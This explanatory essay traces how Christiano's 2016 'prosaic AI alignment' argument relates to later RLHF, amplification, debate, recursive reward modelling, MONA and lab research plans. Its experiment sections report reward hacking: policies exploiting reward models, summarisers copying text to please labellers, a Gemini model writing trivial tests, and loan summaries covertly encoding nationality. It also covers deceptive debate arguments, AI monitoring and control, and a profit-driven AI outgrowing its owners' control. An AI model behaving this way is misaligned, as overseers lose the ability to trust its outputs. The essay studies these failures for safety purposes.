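# How Paul Christiano's "prosaic AI alignment" influenced safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

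## What the 2016 essay argued

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what its operators want it to do. On 19 November 2016, Paul Christiano published a short essay, *Prosaic AI alignment*, urging alignment researchers to concentrate on AI built with existing machine learning methods. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later adopted safety research plans that look a good deal like his advice. How much of that resemblance is due to his influence depends partly on what he claimed, which was narrower than the essay's title suggests, and partly on what other people were already doing in 2016.

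Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on ways to align future machine learning systems.

The word "try" in the definition matters because an aligned system can still fail for lack of skill, and a very skilful system can pursue the wrong goal. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 podcast interview, Christiano gave the examples of pursuing profits or getting users to press the button that says the AI did well. Developers can fairly easily train a system to do either, but neither is what anybody ultimately wants.

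Much of the essay concerns reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In Go, the reward is simple to compute from who wins, but for most things people care about, somebody has to judge the result. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by the researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a system that writes stories for a human to score. A capable system might plagiarise, because copying a story is easier than detecting the copy, and the human would then reward it for cheating.

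### From "conceivable" to "start now"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Christiano called AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. He first claimed only that prosaic AGI is conceivable. In 2016 a programmer could already write a reinforcement learner that might become superhuman with enough computing power and tuning.

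Nothing comparable existed for alignment. There were proposals, but Christiano wrote that researchers would need some good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run. To show the danger, he imagined a company run by software trained to maximise profit. It might beat human firms at making widgets, and also at influencing governments and extorting rivals. The shareholders could keep the proceeds as long as they controlled the computers and the reward signal, and the law could restrain the company while it was weak. Christiano expected both safeguards to fail once such companies became much more powerful than their owners and the police.

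Developers could respond by agreeing to deploy only handicapped systems. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope that way, but he did not consider "probably" good enough. Anyone who doesn't fully comply with the agreement gains an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful systems could overtake an honest majority. He emphasized competitive pressure even more in the 2018 interview, calling it, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, though he then guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it.

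Christiano then argued against waiting for prosaic AGI to exist before working on its alignment. Because prosaic AGI by definition arrives without deep new insight, its builders would learn only which approach had worked, a lot of engineering detail, and the results of their experiments. Having the system might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but Christiano did not think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to having an answer. He concluded that anyone who finds prosaic AGI plausible already knows roughly what the problem will look like, and that "if we can't do meaningful work now, then we have a problem".

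This is more a judgement than a proof. The definition rules out new ideas about intelligence, but experiments on nearly human-level systems could still suggest new ideas about alignment.

### Why this case should come first

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI "should probably be the largest focus" of alignment research because researchers can start easily, the case is important, and nobody has shown it to be hopeless.

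On the ease of the work, Christiano observed that the alignment proposals of the day hardly depended on details that were still unknown, such as the exact network architecture or training tricks. He also argued that if the most likely design has probability *p*, knowing the design in advance speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

In the worst case, each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If *p* = 1/4, a researcher who works on the most likely design today then has a 1/4 chance of doing useful work, and otherwise the work is wasted. An hour of work now therefore achieves, on average, a quarter of what it would if the researcher knew the design, so knowing it would speed the work up fourfold. Under the less extreme assumption that half the value of the work carried over to the other designs, an hour now would achieve 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8 as much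 as an hour spent knowing the design, and the speed-up would shrink to 1.6.

The ceiling applies to the average, so an unlucky researcher can still lose everything. It also requires a list of candidate designs and their probabilities, which nobody has if the eventual design is one that nobody has imagined. It is fair to assume such a list exists in the prosaic case, but outside that case the formula gives no ceiling.

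Christiano thought the work was important mainly because he saw "a reasonable chance (>10%)" of prosaic AGI. He based this estimate on how surprisingly well learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power had done over 30 years compared with methods that require understanding how to think. A reader who thinks AGI will very likely need new insights can still accept the whole argument, because Christiano did not claim that AGI needs none. He also expected any AGI that did rest on new ideas to use many of the same techniques, so the work would partly carry over.

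Christiano also argued from timing. He wrote that if prosaic AGI is possible, there is a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, and that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. An hour is worth more when time is short because fewer people have worked on the problem and returns diminish as more work is done. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI within 15 years is 20%. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of value and the late case 0.8, so the early case holds about 71% of the total. Early AI is also more likely to be prosaic, since there is less time for anyone to discover something new. The argument depends heavily on the tenfold weight, which Christiano offered as a guess from simple heuristics.

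His 10-to-20-year range runs from November 2026 to November 2036. He did not say what probability he meant by "significant" and he made the forecast conditional, so the passing of the first date does not show whether it was right.

Christiano considered the possibility that alignment is easy but set it aside, reasoning that if it is, researchers should be able to solve it soon and move on to other things. He wrote that he felt pessimistic about a world with powerful reinforcement learners that nobody could align.

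### MIRI's objection

Christiano reported that some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, held the opposing view that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. By his account, they thought the most likely route to an aligned AI was to understand intelligence far more deeply, and that humanity was in deep trouble if AGI came first.

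MIRI had put its view a little more mildly the month before, telling donors in October 2016 that it was "relatively pessimistic" about aligning advanced AI without paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, thought that smarter-than-human systems could be built in a huge variety of ways, and that only a small share of those designs could be aligned by anyone. He wanted the first builders of AGI to have more understandable designs to choose from than any available at the time.

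Christiano replied that the problem was worth working on even if it might prove infeasible, for two reasons. First, claims that nobody can solve a problem are very hard to establish, because they have to rule out every possible solution, and he thought the existing arguments fell far short of that standard. Second, if the problem really is infeasible, he thought that would be extremely important to know. It would mean that nobody could catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, so avoiding catastrophe would depend on coordination between developers. Strong evidence of infeasibility might also be the only thing that would persuade AI researchers to change course.

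That is a good argument for trying, but a weaker one for making prosaic AGI the *largest* focus, because a research programme can also make partial progress for years and end with neither a solution nor a convincing proof that none exists.

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares restated MIRI's position that even major progress on making current systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for spreading their genes, but humans want other things and use birth control. Training a large system hard on some target might likewise produce a system with a different internal target. By then, MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks.

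In 2018, the MIRI researcher Yudkowsky gave a more concrete version of the worry in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined training an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is simple to check that the program solves cubes, but not that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A careless team can train on the simple check and move on, while a careful team has to solve a new problem first. Yudkowsky did not call this problem unsolvable, but he thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add about two years to a project.

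In his replies in the same document, Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but objected that MIRI's more abstract research faced them too. Working on the abstract questions, he said, looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought giving up large-scale machine learning altogether would be a very serious handicap, to be accepted only after trying to solve the problem directly and failing. The two sides agreed on many of the difficulties but disagreed about how hard they were, which neither could measure. The summary of *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by the forecasting project AI Impacts, still describes many of these disagreements as messy and imprecise.

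### How the term changed

In the essay, prosaic AI alignment means research on aligning a future system. Experiments on the models of 2016 were not part of the definition, and much of the work Christiano had in mind was theoretical. He wanted a plausible approach that would work however the unknown details turned out.

Four years later, researchers were using the premise to classify alignment work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared schemes for making future advanced AI safe "under the current machine learning paradigm" and explicitly excluded attempts to find a fundamentally different kind of AI. Several of the schemes, including Christiano's own, used AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Hubinger worked at MIRI, so even there at least one researcher was taking the prosaic case seriously.

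*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for the 2022 review of the forum LessWrong, later divided the field into "Prosers", after prosaic alignment, and "Poets", and counted Christiano and most safety staff in industry among the Prosers. People now also use "prosaic alignment" loosely for any empirical safety work on current models, which makes the essay's influence easy to overestimate. A laboratory that tests its latest chatbot for dishonesty is doing prosaic alignment in this loose sense, but it would have commercial reasons to run those tests even without Christiano's essay.

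### What was already under way in 2016

Christiano's premise had already appeared in print before November 2016. That May, MIRI (2016) announced a research programme on what follows if techniques like present-day machine learning succeed in creating AGI. MIRI planned for three people, half of its research team, to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. In the announcement, MIRI thanked Yudkowsky and Christiano for seeding many of the initial ideas.

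*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the full agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, covers eight topics. One is how to train a system to act in ways that help a human overseer judge its performance, the problem illustrated by the plagiarised story. Taylor credited Christiano with naming it "informed oversight". Other topics include getting a classifier to flag cases that its training data leave ambiguous, and limiting side effects. Taylor and colleagues also cite a 2015 post by Christiano for the point that alignment techniques must keep working as systems become more intelligent. Otherwise, a gap opens between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently.

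MIRI and Christiano differed over how much priority the scenario deserved. Taylor thought it plausible enough to merit about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. MIRI staff, answering a question from a donor forum, described the agenda as a plan for a relatively pessimistic scenario in which AGI comes soon and is built with technology no more principled than deep learning. The essay's distinctive contribution is Christiano's argument that researchers should work on this scenario first.

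The other precedent came from people closer to the laboratories. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and several other co-authors. They proposed "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems", and chose problems that researchers could investigate with existing methods. One was how a reinforcement learner can explore its surroundings without doing damage. Another was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that humans cannot judge unaided. The work that laboratory safety teams went on to do is closer to this paper than to the essay, which contains no experiments and proposes no specific ones.

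*Concrete Problems* also had at least one recorded effect. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI wrote that the paper had led it to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on collaboration with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. MIRI's staff had also moved towards Christiano's premise, for separate reasons. They had raised their estimate of the chance of AGI before 2035, and now gave more weight to AGI that resembles current machine learning. One reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Within months it had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, without a large conceptual advance, and researchers inside the laboratories could see this too.

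## The experiments that followed, and what they found

Between 2017 and 2022, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, at first with DeepMind, tested ways of training AI systems from human judgement. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), went from simulated robots to a commercial language model in five years. They designed two others, iterated amplification and debate, for tasks that people cannot judge unaided, but those two have much less experimental support.

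### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people can tell which of two attempts at scrambling an egg went better, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on such comparisons. It uses two neural networks: a policy, which chooses actions, and a reward model, which predicts which behaviour a human would prefer.

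Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in a game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. The software picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and a person marks which is better, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model keeps training on all the comparisons collected so far, including those that show new behaviour the policy has discovered.

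To turn comparisons into a reward, the reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this gives about 73%. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random. The prediction becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. It can never exceed 95%, however far apart the totals are. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the answers people gave.

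On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Human answers were usually a little less useful than simulated error-free ones. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each of which took 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the system beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's score, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labellers comes from a single training run, so the differences between games may partly be due to chance.

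The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Labelling was cheap enough to be practical. They estimated that the labour for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, using simulated answers, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The policy had exploited a reward model that captured only part of the game. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

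Learning from human comparisons was an established research topic several years before Christiano's essay. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same approach as papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and others. Akrour's group had worked with small problems and hand-designed features. The 2017 paper made the approach work with large neural networks, on robots with dozens of moving parts and on games seen only as images.

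### Amplification: training on a human with helpers

RLHF needs a person who can tell which output is better. Nobody can do that reliably for, say, two designs for a city's transit system, and waiting ten years to see which works is far too slow for training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed letting the person break the question up and hand the pieces to copies of the model being trained. The model then learns to imitate the whole team. Four processes run in parallel:

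1. A person takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The software records each decision.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict what the person would ask and how the person would combine the replies.
3. This imitation of the person answers many more questions, again with help from the main model.
4. The main model trains to produce those answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

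One test task shows how the model improves. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a list to a position in the same list. Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after applying the permutation four times. The questioner asks the model where item 5 goes after two applications, and the model answers 12. The questioner then asks where item 12 goes after two applications, and the model's reply is the final answer. Once the model has learned to answer questions about four applications in one step, the questioner can use the same method for eight.

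At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the useful work. Later the person mostly coordinates. If every stage succeeds, the result approximates the judgement of a very large team of people, and the designers never have to write down a goal.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks: applying permutations, evaluating chains of variable assignments, adding up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, finding shortest paths in a network, and finding the root of a tree. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 outside examples per task, each a call to the questioner, while training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

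However, no people took part, and a hard-coded algorithm split up the problems. The researchers wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and the whole method depends on the assumption that they can. The experiments did show that the training loop can be stable, meaning that a model can learn from targets built partly from its own answers without its errors compounding, at least when the problem divides cleanly.

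### Debate: making the systems check each other

Christiano, Amodei and Irving, a researcher at OpenAI, came up with the idea of debate while trying to understand amplification better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

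Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think will settle the question, not every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

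Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth, and a judge can get honest answers to questions far beyond their own ability. Irving and colleagues treated this claim as a hypothesis to test, and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem.

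Suppose the judge is a computer program with only a modest amount of time. Alone, it can solve only fairly easy problems. If somebody gives it a proposed solution, it can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a jigsaw. If it referees a debate between two perfect players, it can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

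For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. She splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge can check. The analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors, neither of which exists.

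In the one formal experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, then used it as the judge. Two debaters who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one honestly and one not, and took turns revealing pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

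Much of the accuracy came from making the liar commit to a false answer. When the liar could leave the false answer open, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters weren't trained but used a search program with full access to the judge, and the researchers decided in advance which debater would be honest. So the experiment supports the claim that honesty wins under good play in this game, but it gives no evidence that training would produce honest debaters. Informal games in which people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog also favoured honesty.

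Irving and colleagues listed many ways debate might fail with people. Judges may believe what they already wanted to believe, and real questions often depend on weighing many weak pieces of evidence, which is hard to do in a single line of argument.

Later trials with human debaters revealed a more specific difficulty, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. If one step in a hundred is false, an opponent who guesses at it will be wrong 99 times out of 100. The opponent can protest that there must be an error somewhere, but a liar can say the same of a sound argument. This casts doubt on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

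Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since responded with theoretical work. In 2023 they designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a much more powerful dishonest opponent. Their 2025 version, prover-estimator debate, addresses obfuscation more directly. One side breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns probabilities to them without having to find the exact flaw. The method is guaranteed to work only for arguments whose conclusions don't change much when those probabilities change slightly, and it is unclear how many important arguments meet this condition.

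In tests with language models, debate has helped judges in some settings but not consistently in others. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found that debate helped weaker AI judges on similar tasks, but had mixed results where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The second setting is closer to overseeing very capable AI, whose advantage would lie in better reasoning, because quoting a passage does little to help a judge assess that reasoning.

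### From story endings to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended RLHF to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained GPT-2, a model that continues text, to write in a given style. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a policy trained on the reward alone soon produces gibberish. People preferred the continuations from a model tuned on 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 86% of the time.

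Ziegler and colleagues also had a longer-term reason for choosing language. They wrote that amplification, debate and similar methods require people and models to communicate, and they presented their work as a step in that direction.

Summaries were harder. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made more progress on them by training their labellers closely and collecting comparisons in large batches. Judges preferred their smaller model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

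The next project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), came much closer to a real test of amplification. A model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers could judge each step without reading the book. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but its average score was well below the human average.

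This time people supplied the judgements, but a fixed rule still split up the task, which caused problems. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model saw only the local passage and reported a marriage proposal. Clues scattered through a mystery novel would be harder still, since each might look too minor to include in a chapter summary. Training on the upper levels of the process didn't improve the results. The project showed that decomposition can help people supervise a long task, but it also produced concrete examples to support the worry that some tasks can't be divided into separate parts.

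OpenAI brought RLHF into a product with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of GPT-3's outputs, and finally used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 against that reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

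### Where RLHF breaks down

A reward model only estimates what people want, and training pushes the policy towards outputs where the estimate is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by optimising increasingly hard against one of their reward models. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher predicted scores went with summaries that people liked less. Larger reward models trained on more data predicted human choices better, but better prediction doesn't remove the problem.

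Training can also go wrong because of the people giving feedback. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisers had become "smart copiers", which mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by humans. Copying is easy to check and rarely introduces false statements, so a labeller in a hurry may reward it. The method worked as designed, but it trained the models to suit the labellers' shortcut.

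InstructGPT had related faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. The model usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3. The "human preferences" used to train it came from about 40 contractors following the researchers' instructions, not from humanity as a whole, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

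None of these experiments tests RLHF on a system more capable than its judges. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that improving current models does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They defended the approach because it quickly shows what works and because several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a component.

### What the papers reveal about influence

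Christiano is an author of all seven papers. Amodei is an author of five, including the one written with DeepMind. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper while at DeepMind and the last two while at OpenAI, and Amanda Askell had moved to Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared. All three laboratories thus had people who knew the methods well.

Wu and colleagues wrote that their approach to supervising hard tasks was "directly inspired" by the amplification paper and by DeepMind's work on recursive reward modelling. They called their method a specific instance of iterated amplification. This is good evidence that Christiano's technical proposals shaped later experiments at OpenAI.

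The evidence that the essay itself influenced these experiments is much weaker. None of the six papers from 2017 to 2021 cites it, while four cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The essay's informality probably doesn't explain the omission, since Irving and colleagues cite a web page by Yudkowsky and a radio programme. Still, the missing citations prove little, because an essay about which problem deserves priority has no obvious place in a paper about methods, and Christiano could act on the essay without citing it.

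The InstructGPT paper comes closest to the essay's reasoning. Ouyang and colleagues wanted methods that would also work for future systems, and they worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that would discourage developers from using an alignment technique. Christiano had similarly argued that handicapped systems would lose out to unsafe ones. But Ouyang and colleagues justified their work mainly by the feedback from improving models already in use, whereas the essay was about preparing for a system that didn't exist yet.

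OpenAI also had a business reason to use RLHF. It gave customers a more useful product, and training the final InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Some version of RLHF for language models would probably have appeared without Christiano, since other researchers were working on similar methods. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and others had, at the same time, trained a summariser by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human ratings. It is less clear that amplification would have appeared without him, because it had no immediate commercial use and these papers mention no comparable rival group working on it.

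## What the three laboratories' research plans say

Papers about experiments rarely explain why a laboratory chose one line of research over another, but all three laboratories have published general research plans. The main ones are OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025).

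As Christiano advised, all three laboratories prepare for AI built with existing methods, and they began before it arrived. They rely much more than he did on experiments with current models. None of the plans mentions his essay, and some credit him more than others.

| Plan | Expected route to advanced AI | Work on current models | Credit to Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Fairly continuous progress from current systems | Yes, including models that customers use | His methods appear, but not his name |
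| Anthropic, 2023 | More computing power, more data and better algorithms | Yes, on the largest models available | Debate appears, but not his name |
| Shah and colleagues (DeepMind), 2025 | The current paradigm continues | Yes, with methods that fit existing training | By name, for several methods |

### DeepMind: recursive reward modelling

DeepMind researchers had published a narrower proposal seven years before their general plan. RLHF works only if a person can judge the results, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training AI agents to help with the judging, a method it called recursive reward modelling. The first agent learns a narrow task from ordinary human feedback. It then helps people judge a second agent on a broader task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

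Suppose the goal is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Somebody would have to read every draft in full to give feedback, which is slow and expensive. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the helpers directly.

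Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, since machine learning already handles other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also assumed that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They noted that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but thought it would hold if the system also had to explain its answer.

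Even if both assumptions hold, the chain of helpers can fail. If no helper checks some aspect of the novel, the author agent may do anything with that aspect. One helper's small errors may also cause larger errors in the next agent, and Leike and colleagues left open whether training could correct them.

Christiano's influence on this proposal is well documented. Leike and colleagues wrote that recursive reward modelling can be thought of as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward models instead of imitation. They took their analogy with complexity theory from the debate paper. Three of them had also written the 2017 RLHF paper with Christiano. They wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than other agents, so that nobody would have an incentive to build unaligned ones, a concern Christiano had raised in the essay.

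### DeepMind's 2025 plan

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building the most advanced AI within the current paradigm, using learning and search with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. They argue that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at close to their historical rates until 2030, and that no rival approach shows similar promise. Because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they favour safety measures that developers could add to existing training at short notice. They accept that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm takes over.

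Shah and colleagues make a stronger claim than Christiano. They consider the current paradigm the most plausible route to AGI, whereas his argument required only a chance above 10% that AGI would be prosaic. In support, they cite the success of large language models and observations by the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton that progress tends to follow computing power. A laboratory could therefore reach Christiano's premise independently of his work.

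His influence is clearer in the methods. DeepMind's "amplified oversight", another name for scalable oversight, aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. For example, an expert would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI had flagged as faulty. Shah and colleagues plan to focus on debate, partly because its theory lets them study some of the problems before superhuman AI exists.

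Better feedback addresses only one source of misalignment, rewarding the wrong behaviour. A system can also learn a goal that fits its training but leads to harmful behaviour in new situations. Shah and colleagues want to reduce that risk by training on a wider range of cases, especially ones that cause failures. In case training fails anyway, they borrow an approach from computer security and propose treating the AI like an untrustworthy employee, with limited access and constant monitoring.

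Shah and colleagues credit Christiano by name for RLHF, iterated amplification and feedback based on approval. Their reference list includes seven informal pieces that he wrote alone, one of them a comment on a forum post, so informality can't explain why it omits the 2016 essay. They also build their account of misalignment around "informed oversight", a term that Taylor credited to Christiano in 2016. They don't cite him where they define it, so counting citations would miss that debt.

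### MONA: rewarding plans that make sense to people

One method in the DeepMind plan, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), goes back to an idea that Christiano published two years before the essay. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to stop AI systems from learning to cheat over several steps, even when nobody notices the cheating.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

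reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer approves actions that look useful for the future. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning up to one point for valid tests and up to one for passing them. In this made-up example, thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the program passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the total, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the AI learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't affect how the AI learns to write tests. Both kinds of test earn 0.9, so the AI gains no advantage by cheating with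 trivial ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a version of Google's Gemini model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did write trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then approved or rejected them from its summaries alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and they penalised summaries that mentioned it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the tone of the model's summaries encoded nationality. In one case, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality had little effect on the model's score, which suggests it wasn't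 using nationality.

Both experiments involved only two steps, and the longer test took place in a toy grid world. MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers. It also rules out good strategies that people don't understand in advance. The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on an action's actual outcome, because the model learned to exploit that signal too.

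Farquhar and colleagues want to understand MONA's drawbacks before much more capable systems need it, but they don't recommend it for current systems. Their reasoning is close to the essay's case for starting early. They write that Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" had a similar conceptual target, and describe their own contribution as making the idea precise enough to test.

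### OpenAI: getting AI to do the research

Leike brought recursive reward modelling with him to OpenAI. He had worked on it and on RLHF at DeepMind for four years before moving in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). In 2022 he wrote OpenAI's research plan with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu.

OpenAI planned to train AI systems on human feedback, then train systems that help people evaluate other AI, and finally train systems to do alignment research. The second stage relied mainly on recursive reward modelling, and the plan also mentions debate and iterated amplification. In one project, a model wrote criticisms of summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

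The third stage of OpenAI's plan departs from the essay, in which Christiano doubted that help from advanced AI would be enough. OpenAI hoped to hand over almost all the intellectual work to AI and have people review the results. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this a more modest goal than solving every alignment problem, because the first system only has to make more progress on alignment than people can.

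OpenAI also thought it could probably build such a system "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI sounds similar, but it concerned new ideas about *intelligence*, and he thought alignment did need new ideas. OpenAI's plan also depends heavily on the assumption that research is easier to judge than to produce. The company acknowledged a more basic danger, that the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

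A year later, OpenAI was less confident in existing ideas. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on aligning AI much smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead it. OpenAI wrote that it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs because people could not reliably supervise such systems. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then run it on a huge scale. To test their methods, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected the misalignment.

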